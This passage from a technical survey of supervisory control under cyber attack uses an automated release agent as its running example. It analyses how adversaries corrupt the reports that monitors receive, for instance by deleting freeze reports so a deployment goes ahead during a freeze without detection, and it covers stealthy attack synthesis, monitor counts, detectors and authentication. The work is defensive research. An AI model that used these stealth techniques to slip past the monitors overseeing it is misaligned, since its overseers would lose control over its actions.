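f(y) = Σᵤ ∪ { σ ∈ Σ_c : wσ ∈ K for some w ∈ K and A ∈ 𝒜 with y ∈ A(P(w)) }

This supervisor enables a controllable event if at least one permitted history could have produced the delivered string y and allows that event next. The proof proceeds one event at a time, starting from the empty history, which all three languages contain. Suppose that K, L_min and L_max agree on all histories up to some length. If K permits σ after the true history, the supervisor enables σ whatever the adversary delivers, because the true history satisfies the condition above. If the supervisor enables σ and σ is uncontrollable, controllability guarantees that K permits it. If σ is controllable, K permits σ after some history that could have produced y, and observability guarantees that K also permits it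 after the true history. The three languages therefore agree on histories that are one event longer.

Wakaiki and colleagues call this supervisor permissive and also describe an anti-permissive one, which enables σ only if K permits it after every permitted history that could have produced y and that σ can follow. Both supervisors enforce K exactly when the two conditions hold. If K is controllable but not observable under attack, the permissive supervisor still never refuses a permitted event, and the anti-permissive one still never allows a forbidden event. For the release agent facing deleted freezes, the permissive supervisor sometimes deploys during a freeze, and the anti-permissive one never deploys.

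A rule that fails this condition might still be enforceable against a real adversary, because set-valued maps let the modeled adversary contradict messages it has already delivered. The theorem also does not cover supervisors that keep their policy secret or make random choices.

### Removing the symbols of every pair of attacks

The condition refers to infinitely many histories and deliveries, so a designer cannot check it case by case. Wakaiki and colleagues reduce it to a finite number of ordinary observability tests for the symbol-removal attacks A_α, in which an adversary can insert and delete the symbols in α without limit. If the possible attacks are A_α₁, …, A_α_M, then K is observable under this attack set if and only if, for every pair i and j (including i = j), it is observable in the ordinary sense after the channel erases all the symbols in αᵢ ∪ αⱼ.

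It may seem odd to erase the symbols of two attacks when only one takes place. The reason is that two different adversaries can make two different histories look alike. Suppose v and v′ are honest observations that become identical once the symbols in both α₁ and α₂ are removed. A string that either adversary could have produced can be built as follows:

1. Start with v and delete every symbol in α₁.
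2. Insert the α₁ symbols that appear in v′, in the corresponding places.

The result differs from v only in symbols from α₁ and from v′ only in symbols from α₂, so the first adversary could have delivered it in place of v, and the second in place of v′. Conversely, if v and v′ can both lead to the same delivered string, erasing both sets of symbols makes them identical. The supervisor can therefore confuse v with v′ exactly when they become identical after both sets are erased. If the designer knew which adversary was present, erasing only that adversary's symbols would be enough.

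Erasing test results does not change whether the release agent has followed its deployment rule, but erasing freezes can. The supervisor can therefore enforce the rule exactly if only the test channel may be compromised, even if the adversary invents any number of results. It cannot do so if the only channel that reports freezes may be compromised. A stricter rule that required a passed test before deployment could not be enforced exactly in either case.

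### The security-log example

Wakaiki and colleagues apply the test to a security example in which a supervisor decides whether to grant a user access to a secure service. A legitimate user stays in a clean state. An attacker works through exploits 1 to M in order, and a separate log records each one. After the last exploit, the attacker holds credentials for the service, so the supervisor must refuse access and should be able to deauthorise the user. It must not deauthorise a user in the clean state, because that would deny service to a legitimate user. In the intermediate states, either decision is acceptable. The attacker may control one of the M logs, and the supervisor doesn't know which.

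With one log, removing its symbol leaves the supervisor unable to distinguish a clean user from a successful attacker, so exact enforcement is impossible.

Two logs are still not enough. The test removes the symbols of both, even though no adversary in the set controls both, and nothing then distinguishes the clean state from the final one. Wakaiki and colleagues give a string that makes the problem concrete. The supervisor observes

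grant access, exploit 1

There are two possible explanations. The attacker may have carried out both exploits after the first grant and erased the entry for exploit 2, in which case the supervisor must refuse the next request for access. Or the user may be legitimate and the entry for exploit 1 may be a false one in the compromised log, in which case the supervisor must grant the request. The remaining log can't show which explanation is correct, because the supervisor doesn't know which log to trust.

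With three logs, the rule passes. Even if any two symbols are removed, the third still shows that the user has left the clean state by the time all three exploits are complete. The supervisor checks the entries since it last granted access or deauthorised the user. If they report at most one exploit, it allows access. If they report two different exploits, it refuses access and enables deauthorisation. This works because one compromised log can falsely report only one exploit for a legitimate user and can hide only one of an attacker's three. The supervisor has to count distinct logs rather than entries, since a compromised log can repeat its own entry any number of times. The same rule works for any larger M, and the supervisor needs only M + 1 states, one for "no exploit seen" and one for each exploit that might have appeared first.

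The general construction follows the same reasoning. For each pair of attacks i and j, the designer builds an ordinary supervisor fᵢⱼ that ignores the symbols of both. The combined supervisor enables an event if there is some suspect i for which all the supervisors fᵢ₁, …, fᵢ_M agree to enable it. Suppose that the real attack is k. All the supervisors that ignore k's symbols decide as they would on honest data, so they agree on every permitted event. The group for any other suspect i includes fᵢₖ, which also ignores k's symbols and vetoes any forbidden event. (If the delivered string could not have come from either attack in a pair, that pair's supervisor enables only uncontrollable events.)

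### How many freeze monitors the release agent needs

The pairwise test also shows how many independent reports of a freeze are enough. The count below is a derivation from the theorem, not a result that Wakaiki and colleagues state. Suppose that n monitors report freezes and the adversary controls at most t of them, but nobody knows which. The derivation assumes the following:

- Every honest monitor reports a freeze if and only if one is in force.
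- The supervisor waits until all honest reports have arrived and treats silence as "no freeze". No freeze begins between the last report and the deployment.
- Corrupt monitors can coordinate and report anything, but they cannot send a report in another monitor's name.
- Approvals arrive unaltered, and the adversary cannot change the supervisor's command.

Each possible attack corresponds to a set of at most t monitors. Two such sets together can contain up to 2t monitors, and the test requires at least one report to remain after their removal. Exact enforcement therefore needs

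n ≥ 2t + 1

To see why 2t monitors are too few, suppose t of them report a freeze and the other t are silent. The silent monitors may be corrupt and hiding a real freeze, or the reporting monitors may be corrupt and raising a false alarm. The supervisor must block deployment in the first case and allow it in the second, but it receives the same reports in both.

If at most t of 2t + 1 monitors are corrupt, the supervisor can enforce a deployment freeze by blocking deployment whenever at least t + 1 monitors report one. During a real freeze, at least t + 1 honest monitors report it. When there is no freeze, the corrupt monitors can produce at most t false reports, so a legitimate deployment goes ahead.

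If the designer only needs to prevent deployment during a freeze, t + 1 monitors are enough. The supervisor blocks deployment if any monitor reports a freeze, and at least one monitor must be honest because at most t can be corrupt. However, a single corrupt monitor can stop every deployment by repeating a false report. With only t monitors, all of them could be corrupt, so the supervisor could learn nothing from their reports and the only safe policy would be never to deploy.

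The number of reports needed to block deployment can be set anywhere between these extremes. If k reports are required, the supervisor remains safe while at most n − k monitors hide a freeze, and legitimate deployments remain possible while at most k − 1 monitors invent one. With three monitors, the choices are:

| Reports needed to block deployment | Corrupt monitors tolerated without an unsafe deployment | Corrupt monitors tolerated without a blocked legitimate deployment |
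|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

Deleting reports and forging them may not be equally easy. If the adversary can silence at most s monitors and forge reports from at most r, the same argument gives n ≥ s + r + 1. An adversary who can only block connections has r = 0, so s + 1 monitors allow exact enforcement, and the right rule is to block the action if any monitor reports. If the adversary can silence up to t monitors, the ability to forge alarms from up to t as well raises the number of monitors needed from t + 1 to 2t + 1.

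These counts apply to components that the adversary has to compromise separately. Suppose five monitors send their reports through two gateways, three through one and two through the other, and either gateway may be corrupt. Each attack set then contains every report sent through one gateway, and the two sets together contain all five reports, so the rule fails the test. Five independent monitors would have tolerated two corrupt ones. Adding monitors does not help if every report reaches the supervisor through a single router that may be corrupt.

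The assumption that the supervisor waits for the honest reports is just as important. If it may decide before they arrive, it cannot distinguish a freeze that has just begun from no freeze, however many monitors there are. In a real deployment, some time always passes between the last report and the release, and this result does not protect against a freeze that begins during that time.

### Attacks on both channels and guarantees in one direction

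Lin and others extended this theory to adversaries who can also change commands, using the ALTER attack languages and the set Σ_c^a of attackable commands. *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Zheng, Shu and Lin, 2026) studies guarantees that only limit what the system can do. The upper bound, called the large language, contains every history that can occur under some delivered observation and some altered command, so it corresponds to L_max with command attacks included. If the large language equals K, the adversary cannot cause a forbidden history, although it may still prevent permitted ones.

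Two conditions are necessary and sufficient for such a supervisor, where CA stands for cyber attack. The first, CA-controllability, treats attackable commands as if they were uncontrollable:

K(Σᵤ ∪ Σ_c^a) ∩ L ⊆ K

If the adversary can enable deploy, the release agent fails this condition no matter how many honest monitors it has. The second condition, CA-observability, requires that whenever K permits σ after w, the adversary can deliver at least one string after w that rules out every permitted history in which σ would be possible but forbidden. Exact enforcement requires every string the adversary might deliver after w to rule out those histories.

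Suppose a rule blocks deployment whenever either of two monitors reports a freeze, and one of the monitors may be corrupt. During a real freeze, the honest monitor will report it, so deployment is always blocked. After a legitimate approval, both monitors may stay silent, and deployment can safely proceed because their silence means there is no freeze. However, the adversary can still block a legitimate deployment by sending a false alarm through the corrupt monitor.

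When a designer combines two rules, the language that obeys both is the intersection of their languages. If both languages are observable in the ordinary sense, so is their intersection. Zheng and colleagues show that this is not always true of CA-observability. Two rules that pass the test separately may fail it together, so the designer has to test the combination. The union of two CA-observable languages may also fail the test, so a rule that fails may have no single largest part that passes.

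Zheng and colleagues construct a stricter rule when the original fails. They first remove every state from which uncontrollable or attackable events could lead to a forbidden state. Their supervisor keeps a list of the states consistent with the observations it has received, and enables an event only if the event is safe in all of them. The resulting behaviour satisfies both conditions and stays within the original rule. However, the list may include states that the supervised system could never reach, so the supervisor may block more events than necessary. Finding a maximal version is an open problem.

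Staying within an upper bound does not guarantee that an agent completes its work, because a supervisor that refuses everything also stays within it. *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for Small Language Under Cyber Attacks* (Xiaojun Wang, Shu and Lin, 2025) therefore studies the lower bound, called the small language, which contains the histories that remain possible under every delivery and every altered command. If this language contains the histories needed for a task, no attack in the model can prevent the task.

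The small language cannot contain an attackable command, because the adversary could disable it. Ordinarily, a designer whose required language fails the conditions can enlarge it until it passes, because the whole plant language always passes. Xiaojun Wang and colleagues point out that here even the whole plant language may therefore fail, because it may contain attackable commands. They identify the largest part of the plant language that avoids this problem, and prove that a smallest suitable enlargement exists whenever the required tasks lie within that part.

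### Exact and nonblocking supervisors under attack

Lin and colleagues show that checking the two bounds separately is not enough for a designer who needs both safety and completed tasks, because the supervisor that achieves one bound may differ from the supervisor that achieves the other. For example, suppose the release agent has two monitors, one possibly corrupt. The largest language matches the rule if a freeze report from either monitor blocks deployment, while the smallest language matches it if blocking requires freeze reports from both. No single supervisor achieves both bounds, since exact enforcement needs three monitors.

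Lin and colleagues call a supervisor deterministic if its large and small languages are the same. They prove that one exists for a language J if and only if two conditions hold. First, attackable commands cannot lead outside J, and J cannot contain any of them, which combines the requirements on commands from both bounds. Second, if an event is permitted after w and possible but forbidden after w′, the adversary cannot deliver the same string after both. With a single observation attack and no command attacks, this is the same as the condition in Wakaiki and colleagues' theorem.

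Corruption is harmful only if it hides a distinction that the supervisor needs to enforce the rule. In one example, a robot on a grid of 25 cells can move only right or down. It has to travel from one corner to the opposite one and avoid three cells that contain objects. One adversary always reports moves from the second column to the third as moves from the first to the second. The supervisor can still count the moves and locate the robot, so it can enforce the rule exactly. Another adversary deletes every report of a move from the first column to the second. The supervisor then cannot tell these two columns apart, but no decision depends on the difference.

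A third adversary can add false reports of downward moves when the robot enters cell 13. The supervisor then cannot tell whether the robot is in cell 13 or in cell 18, directly below it. Moving right is safe from cell 13 but runs the robot into an object from cell 18, so the supervisor cannot enforce the rule exactly.

Command attacks are harder to tolerate. Lin and colleagues find that safety in the robot example requires protecting the four types of movement command that could take the robot into an object. Exact enforcement requires protecting every movement command, because disabling any one of them would block some permitted route. Both results assume that an adversary who can alter a command can both enable and disable it.

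The same conditions determine whether a supervisor can be nonblocking. Lin and colleagues require that a run can always finish, and that if a controllable event is possible under one attack, no other attack can make the supervised system refuse it. They prove that the second requirement is equivalent to the large and small languages being equal. Their definition is stricter than the ordinary meaning of nonblocking. A release agent that hands a frozen release back to the user can always finish its run, but it fails this definition if a false alarm can stop a legitimate deployment.

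When these conditions fail, Lin and colleagues suggest either learning more about the adversary, so that the attack languages can be smaller, or restricting the system's behaviour. Based on the monitor count, another possible remedy is to add independent reports of the fact the decision depends on.

### Supervisors that generate commands

All these results concern a supervisor that can only allow or refuse events. Yu Wang and colleagues study a stronger one that can generate and rewrite commands. By contrast, they conclude that if the plant is deterministic, attacks on observations do not affect which languages the supervisor can enforce.

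In one example, the plant accepts commands i₁ and i₂ in any order, and the goal is to make them alternate. The adversary changes every observation to i₁. A supervisor that can only pass or refuse events cannot produce the alternating sequence from this input, but one that rewrites every second i₁ as i₂ can. It doesn't need truthful observations because its model of the plant already specifies the effect of each command.

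This result offers little help to the release agent, because its supervisor cannot work out from its own commands whether the tests passed or an incident triggered a freeze. Even with a perfect model of the deployment process, the supervisor would know what happens after each event but not which one occurred. Yu Wang and colleagues also find that attacks on observations can matter again when the plant is nondeterministic.

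### The cost of testing and building a supervisor

Testing whether a supervisor exists often takes much less computation than building one. For the symbol-removal attacks, the pairwise test takes polynomial time. With M possible attacks, there are (M² + M)/2 pairs, counting each attack paired with itself, and each pair requires one ordinary observability test. In the security-log example, Wakaiki and colleagues put the total worst-case computation at order M⁵. The method described earlier, which makes a separate copy of the plant for each possible attack and runs a single test on the enlarged automaton, takes order M⁴. It therefore requires less computation if the designer only wants to know whether a supervisor exists.

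The designer can often skip most of the pairs, because a rule that passes with a large set of symbols removed also passes with any subset of them removed. With seven monitors, up to three of them corrupt, there are 35 groups of three suspects and therefore 630 pairs. The largest combined sets contain six monitors, and there are only seven such sets, so seven tests are enough.

Building a supervisor can take time exponential in the number of plant states, |X|. With M possible attacks, the pairwise method builds on the order of M² supervisors, each for the original plant. The copying method builds only one, but for a plant about M times as large, which makes the exponent about M times as large too. Powers of two can illustrate this growth, though they don't estimate running times. For a plant with ten states and four possible attacks, the pairwise method gives 4² × 2¹⁰, or about 16,000, and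 the copying method gives 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

In the table, N is the number of states after the designer has replaced each attackable transition with an automaton for its attack language.

| Task | Method | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build a supervisor for M symbol-removal attacks | One supervisor for each pair of attacks | Order M²·e^\|X\| |
| Build a supervisor for M symbol-removal attacks | One copy of the plant for each attack | Order e^(M\|X\|) |
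| Test CA-observability | Zheng and colleagues' algorithm | Order 2^(2^N)·N·\|Σ\| |
| Test the observability condition for deterministic control | Lin and colleagues' algorithm | Order \|X\|·\|Σₒ\|·2^N, where Σₒ is the set of observable events |

CA-observability is the weaker guarantee, but testing for it takes more computation. It requires only one safe delivery, so Zheng and colleagues' algorithm has to track every conclusion the supervisor might have reached about the plant's state. Each conclusion is a set of states, and the algorithm tracks sets of these sets, which makes its running time doubly exponential. With N = 10, the bound already contains the factor 2¹⁰²⁴. This bound is for one algorithm, and Zheng and colleagues do not show that every method must be as slow.

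Lin and colleagues likewise allow that a faster test may exist for deterministic control, and the form of the condition suggests one. The condition fails only if two permitted histories can produce the same delivered string but require different decisions. A program can therefore follow two copies of the attacked plant in parallel and keep only the steps in which both produce the same observation. It has at most N² pairs of states to search, so the test runs in polynomial time. This shortcut does not work for CA-observability, because comparing two histories cannot establish whether one delivery is safe against all the others.

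An automaton can also be much smaller than the worst case. In the robot example with replaced reports, the automaton that tracks the supervisor's knowledge has 25 states, the same number as the plant, although the general bound allows up to 2²⁵.

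## Attacks that escape detection, and detectors built against them

An adversary who deletes freeze reports can get the release agent to deploy during a freeze, while every message the supervisor receives still fits an attack-free run. *Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find every attack of this kind. The attacker can insert and delete reports of a chosen set of compromised events. It aims to bring the plant into a critical state that the supervisor would prevent if the channels were uncompromised. It must also remain stealthy, because a monitor raises an alarm at the first sequence that could not occur without an attack.

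### The attack as a game

Meira-Góes and colleagues represent the attack as a game on a graph called an Insertion-Deletion Attack structure (IDA). The players are the supervisor, whose rules fix its moves in advance, and the environment, which combines the plant and the attacker. Each position in the game records which states the plant could be in, as far as the attacker can tell, and which state the supervisor has reached from the messages it received. If those messages form an impossible sequence, the supervisor's state becomes "dead", which means the attacker has been caught.

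The supervisor moves by issuing a command. The environment then has three kinds of move:

- An event happens and its report gets through, which updates both parts of the position.
- An event happens and the attacker deletes the report, which updates only the plant's part.
- The attacker inserts a report of an event that did not happen, which updates only the supervisor's part.

For the release agent, suppose that freeze is the only compromised event. One path through the game is:

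| Move | Real state of the release | State according to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| test_ok, delivered | Tests passed | Tests passed |
| approve, delivered | Approved | Approved |
| freeze, deleted | Approved, freeze in force | Approved |
| deploy | Deployed during a freeze (critical) | Deployed normally |

The supervisor receives "test_ok, approve, deploy", which is an ordinary successful run. Deleting an earlier freeze would be just as safe, because everything that can follow a freeze can also happen in a run without one.

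An attacker that can tamper with approvals has to be more careful. If it inserts an approval before any test result, the monitor detects the attack at once. A forged approval after test_ok looks normal, but if the reviewer then approves the release, the supervisor will receive two approvals in a run that allows only one. The attacker must therefore be ready to delete the genuine approval.

To find all stealthy strategies, a program first builds the game by following every possible move from the starting position. It then prunes the game using the standard method for building a supervisor, with the attacker in the supervisor's role and the dead state as the outcome to avoid. The attacker controls what happens to reports of compromised events, but not the supervisor's commands or any other reports. The program removes the dead positions, then repeatedly removes any position from which a move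 outside the attacker's control could lead to a removed one, until no such positions remain.

Any remaining path to a critical state gives an attack. The simplest algorithm takes the shortest such path and adds a response to every other event that could occur along the way. Meira-Góes and colleagues call the attack strong if the attacker can be certain it has succeeded, and weak if the plant may have reached a critical state but the attacker cannot tell.

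The pruned game provably contains every stealthy attack of the type under study. If it contains no critical state, no such attack can cause damage within the model. Finding an attack is less conclusive, because an attack counts even if it causes damage in only one possible run. For example, deleting freeze reports achieves nothing in a run without a freeze. The definition of stealth also excludes any strategy that could be exposed in even one run, whereas a real attacker might accept a small risk of exposure, especially if the damage would be done by then.

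The game is manageable for small systems. If the supervisor can observe every event, the game has at most 2|X||Q| positions, where |X| is the number of plant states and |Q| is the number of supervisor states, including the dead one. The release agent needs about twelve of each, which gives at most 288 positions. If some events are unobservable, the bound rises to 2^(|X|+1)|Q|, or 98,304 for the same numbers.

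An automatically generated attack can still be too complicated for a designer to tell what to fix. *Identification of System Vulnerability under a Smart Sensor Attack* (Tai, Lin and Su, 2022) simplifies a known attack by merging its states wherever this leaves its effect unchanged, which makes it easier to see which observations the attacker relies on. The freeze attack reduces to a single state with one instruction, to delete every freeze report, so the designer should protect that report first.

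### How quickly the attacker can act

Some attacks need several changes in a row, and the plant may produce another event before the attacker has finished. Suppose the release rule also requires a passed test, and the attacker can tamper only with test results. When the tests fail, the attacker wants to delete test_fail and insert test_ok. If the reviewer's approval arrives between these two changes, the supervisor receives an approval with no test result before it, which is an impossible sequence.

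Meira-Góes and colleagues define three types of attack, which differ in how long the plant waits:

- In an **unbounded** attack, the plant waits while the attacker makes any number of changes, so the replacement is safe.
- In a **bounded** attack, the plant waits for a limited number of symbols after each event. The count includes the deletion, so this replacement needs a limit of at least two.
- In an **interruptible** attack, the plant may move after any change, so every partly finished edit must also be stealthy. The pruning step removes this replacement.

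An interruptible attacker can still defeat the stricter rule by inserting test_ok before the tests finish and deleting the real result when it arrives. The only other event that can occur in between is a freeze, which can also follow a passed test in an honest run. Only a monitor with a clock could detect that the result came too early.

The right type depends on the attacker's position. A compromised router can hold a message, edit it and forward the new version, so the supervisor can never see a half-finished edit. The interruptible type better fits an attacker who sends forged messages alongside genuine ones.

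### Detection while harm can still be prevented

An attack that is eventually detected can still do damage, so the timing of detection matters. Carvalho, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems*, leave the existing supervisor in place and add an intrusion-detection module that watches the same observations. Once the module is certain that an attack has occurred, it switches the system to a safe mode that permanently disables every controllable event. They consider four classes of attack:

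| Class | Example for the release agent | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator enablement | The deployment service receives a deploy command that the supervisor refused | Deployment during a freeze |
| Actuator disablement | A permitted deploy command never arrives | A legitimate release is blocked |
| Sensor erasure | The freeze report disappears | Deployment during a freeze |
| Sensor insertion | A forged approval arrives | Deployment without a reviewer |

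Carvalho and colleagues set aside actuator disablement because it cannot cause an unsafe state. For the other three classes, they treat the attacker's actions as faults and use a technique from fault diagnosis. The module lists every plant state consistent with its observations and labels each by whether reaching it required an attack. It reports an attack when every state on the list has a label showing that one was required.

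The condition for this defence to work is called GF-safe controllability, where GF stands for "general form". In any history that contains an attack and later reaches an unsafe state, the observations must rule out every attack-free history while at least one controllable event still remains before the unsafe state. The supervisor can then refuse that event. If the attacker can override a command, refusing that command does not count.

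The defence can fail in three ways. Harm may occur while an innocent explanation remains, as happens when the attacker deletes the freeze report.

Detection may also come too late to prevent the harm. If an attacker forces a deployment that the supervisor refused, the module detects the attack as soon as it observes the deployment, but the release has already happened.

Finally, detection may come before the harm but after the last chance to prevent it. In one of Carvalho and colleagues' examples, an attacker enables a command that the supervisor has refused. The module detects this immediately, while the plant is still safe, but no supervisor can disable the next event, which leads to the unsafe state. A release that completes by itself once started would have the same problem.

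A second source of evidence helps only if it arrives in time. For example, a ticketing system outside the attacker's reach could reveal a deleted freeze report, but only if the supervisor holds each deployment until that system shows no open incidents.

The same plant can resist one attack and be vulnerable to another. Carvalho and colleagues model two vehicles on a one-way road with four sections, where traffic lights and vehicle detectors keep them from occupying the same section. If the attacker erases the reports of vehicles entering section 3, the vehicles never collide, but they can get stuck. If the attacker forges a report that one vehicle has entered section 4 while it is still in section 3, the lights can let the other vehicle into section 3 too. The observations match those of a run without an attack, so the detection module never detects the forgery.

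A system can pass the test for each class of attack separately and still be vulnerable to an attacker who combines them. Carvalho and colleagues describe a variant of one of their examples in which erasing a report causes no harm by itself, but erasing it and then inserting another leads to an unsafe state.

The safe mode also lets an attacker stop a release by inserting one impossible approval, which would make the module disable deployment permanently. Carvalho and colleagues assume that an attacker will never insert a report the supervisor does not expect, because this would expose the attack and gain nothing. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to cause an unsafe deployment, but not if the attacker wants to stop a release. They describe their response as deliberately simple and leave more refined ones to future work. For an agent, one option is to pause the run and ask a person to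 check the disputed event through another channel.

### Possible histories that are unlikely

The detectors described so far check only whether an honest run could have produced the observations. *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata* (Fahim, Oliveira and Meira-Góes, 2025) also considers how likely an honest run is to produce them. In a probabilistic automaton, each transition has a probability, and a history's probability is the product of those along its path. When the supervisor disables an event, the probabilities of the remaining events increase in proportion so that they still add up to one.

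Let s be the true history during an attack, and let y be the sequence that the supervisor receives. Fahim and colleagues define the detection level as

det(s) = P_attack(s) / (P_attack(s) + P_normal(y))

P_attack(s) is the probability of s in the attacked system, and P_normal(y) is the probability of y in the honest one. If y is impossible in an honest run, P_normal(y) is zero and the detection level is 1. A level of 0.5 means an attack and an honest run are equally likely explanations, before considering how common attacks are.

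The detector must decide at the first point where one more controllable event could cause the harm. A system is λ-sensor-attack detectable if the detection level at every such point is at least λ, where λ is greater than 0.5 and at most 1. This condition must hold for every successful attack strategy that responds to all possible events and never inserts an event the supervisor has disabled.

Fahim and colleagues illustrate this with an autonomous car following another car. At each step, the gap shrinks with probability 0.1, grows with probability 0.1, or stays the same with probability 0.8. The gap starts at two cells, and the supervisor forbids the car from closing a gap of one. With that move disabled, a gap of one grows with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, instead of 0.1.

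Suppose the gap stays the same and then shrinks to one, and the attacker then inserts a false report that it has grown again. The true history has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The honest history that would produce the same observations has probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.111, or about 0.0089. The detection level is therefore 0.08/(0.08 + 0.0089) = 0.9. A monitor that checks only for impossible sequences would miss this attack, because the gap often grows in honest runs.

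A level of 0.9 means that the observations are nine times as likely under an attack as without one, not that the chance of an attack is 90 per cent. If only one run in a thousand is attacked, a run at this level has just under a 1 per cent chance of having been attacked, so a detector that stopped every such run would mostly stop honest ones.

The same calculation for the release agent shows which attacks stand out. Suppose 80 per cent of builds pass their tests, reviewers approve 90 per cent of passing builds and 5 per cent of failing ones, and a freeze follows 2 per cent of approvals. For simplicity, assume freezes occur at no other time.

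| Attack | Probability of the true history | Probability of the reported history in an honest run | Detection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge an approval after failed tests | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Forge an approval after passed tests | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Delete a freeze after an approved, passing build | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0144 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.02 |

A forged approval for a failed build is conspicuous because reviewers rarely approve failed builds, but a deleted freeze is almost invisible because most runs have no freeze. The attacker can choose the least conspicuous attack, so the protection of the whole system depends on how easily that attack can be detected.

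Fahim and colleagues find this lowest detection level by searching for the shortest path through a graph. The length of each step is log(p/q), where p is the step's probability under attack and q is the probability of the reported step in an honest run. The lengths along a path add up to the logarithm of the overall ratio. If the shortest path has length v, the lowest detection level is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). In the car example, v is log 9, which gives 0.9 for every attack in the class. The calculation takes polynomial time.

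If a loop has negative total length, the attacker can push the detection level as close to zero as it likes by repeating the loop. Such a loop could arise if the agent reruns its tests and the attacker reports each unlikely failure as a pass. With the figures above, each round would divide the ratio by four. Fahim and colleagues prove that a system with such a loop is not detectable at any λ in their range.

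The measure compares one true history with one reported history, so it can miss patterns across many runs. If an attacker deletes every freeze report, the record eventually shows a suspiciously long run of approvals. The chance of n approvals in a row is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one in nine after 109 approvals. By then, the attacker would probably have hidden about two freezes. An attacker who deletes only one report would leave almost no statistical trace.

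An attacker can also imitate normal frequencies. For example, it could delete every genuine approval and insert forged ones at random, for 90 per cent of passing builds and 5 per cent of failing ones. The supervisor's record would then have exactly the same probabilities as an honest one, so no statistical test of that record alone could do better than guessing. Fahim and colleagues' theorem does not cover this attacker because it applies only to attackers that always respond to the same history in the same way.

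An attacker that imitates the reviewer can approve only one failing build in twenty, so it may have to wait a long time to release a particular one. Imitation hardly restricts the attacker if its malicious build passes the tests. Catching this attacker requires evidence from outside the record, such as the reviewer's own account of which builds they approved.

All these calculations assume that the designer knows the normal probabilities, which is a much stronger assumption for a language-model agent than for a simple machine.

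### Delayed and reordered messages

Tai and colleagues point out that when a channel can reorder messages, attackers find it harder to cause damage but easier to hide tampering. If an approval can reach the supervisor before a test result that was sent earlier, the attacker can insert an approval at the start of the run without being caught immediately. The attacker must still keep the complete record plausible after the longest possible delay.

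Tai and colleagues place their attacker at the entrance to the observation channel, so its forged messages face the same delays as genuine ones. The attacker can choose what to send but not exactly when it arrives, and the attack must stay hidden whatever order the messages arrive in. They find such attacks by treating the attacker as a supervisor, much as Meira-Góes and colleagues do, and show how to compute the most permissive hidden attack.

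### What the attacker knows about the supervisor

Meira-Góes and colleagues assume the attacker has complete models of the plant and the supervisor and observes everything the supervisor can. For sensor insertion, Carvalho and colleagues likewise assume the attacker always knows the supervisor's current state. Tai and colleagues allow the attacker to observe fewer events than the supervisor.

These assumptions affect positive and negative results differently. If a fully informed attacker has no stealthy strategy, an attacker with the same powers and less information has none either. But if a stealthy strategy exists, a less informed attacker may not find it, or may be detected while trying. For example, an attacker who does not know that tests must come before approval could send the forged approval too early.

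Keeping the rules secret is a weak defence for an agent, because an attacker may be able to read an open-source harness or work out its rules from earlier runs. Some attacks also need very little knowledge. An attacker can succeed by deleting every freeze report, without knowing the supervisor's current state, the test result or whether the reviewer has approved the release.

The defender also needs an accurate model of the plant and supervisor, because the monitor uses only that model to determine which runs are normal. If reviewers sometimes approve urgent fixes before the tests finish and the model leaves this out, the monitor will flag a genuine approval as an attack. Adding that behaviour to the model removes the false alarm, but it also gives an attacker a time when a forged approval would look plausible.

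## What authentication protects and what it leaves open

The attacks described so far work because the supervisor cannot tell a forged report from a genuine one, or a deleted report from one that was never sent. Cryptography removes some of the adversary's options, so a designer can justify smaller attack languages.

### The Dolev–Yao adversary

Researchers often analyse cryptographic protocols against an adversary that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. This adversary can intercept, block, modify or create any message between the parties (Barthe, 2026, *Formalization of Security*). The model assumes perfect cryptography, so the adversary cannot decrypt a message or forge a signature without the key.

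Messages in this model have internal structure, unlike event labels in an automaton. Let mac(k, m) be an authentication tag for message m under the secret key k. Anyone who knows both k and m can compute the tag, but no rule lets an adversary recover k from a tag or produce a tag for a new message without k. The adversary remembers every message it sees and can send anything it can build from what it knows.

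In the automata models, the designer decides in advance which strings the adversary can deliver. In the Dolev–Yao model, what the adversary can deliver follows from the protocol and the adversary's knowledge, which grows during the run. However, the Dolev–Yao model doesn't specify which actions a supervisor should allow. A designer can therefore use protocol analysis to find which reports an adversary can forge, delete or replay, and encode those capabilities in the attack languages.

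A protocol can be insecure even if its cryptography is perfect. Barthe cites Lowe's discovery of a man-in-the-middle attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol. After that discovery, researchers used the Dolev–Yao model extensively to verify protocols. Some of their tools search a finite number of sessions, while others can reason about an unlimited number.

### Protecting a freeze report

Suppose the incident system and the release agent's supervisor share a key k. The incident system sends the message m = "freeze, release 41" with the tag mac(k, m). The supervisor recomputes the tag and discards the message if the tags differ. An adversary on the network can no longer forge a freeze message. It can still alter a genuine one, but the supervisor will discard the result, so altering a message achieves no more than deleting it. The message has to name the release, or the adversary could use a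 genuine message about one release against another.

A message's authentication tag remains valid after the message arrives, so an adversary that recorded a freeze report for release 41 can deliver it again after the company has lifted the freeze. The incident system can expose this replay by including a sequence number in the authenticated message. A repeated number reveals a replay, a lower number after a higher one reveals reordering, and a skipped number reveals a missing message.

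The supervisor notices a gap only when a later message arrives. Suppose a single server numbers every report in a run, and the supervisor stops at the first gap. If y is the true sequence of reports, the adversary can deliver

A(y) = { v : v is a prefix of y }

The adversary now has far fewer options, but it can still cut off a final freeze report, which leaves the supervisor with the same ambiguity as an erased freeze. If tests, approvals and freezes come from separate servers with separate counters, the adversary can also change the order in which the three streams arrive.

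The rule depends on the absence of a freeze, and nobody can authenticate a message that was never sent, so the supervisor needs a positive report that no freeze is in force. Before each deployment, it can send the incident system a nonce, a random value used only once. The incident system replies with "clear" or "freeze", the release number and the nonce, all covered by a tag. If no valid reply arrives within five seconds, the supervisor records a timeout event.

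The deadline turns deletion into a visible event. The attack languages become

A_clear = {clear, timeout}
A_freeze = {freeze, timeout}

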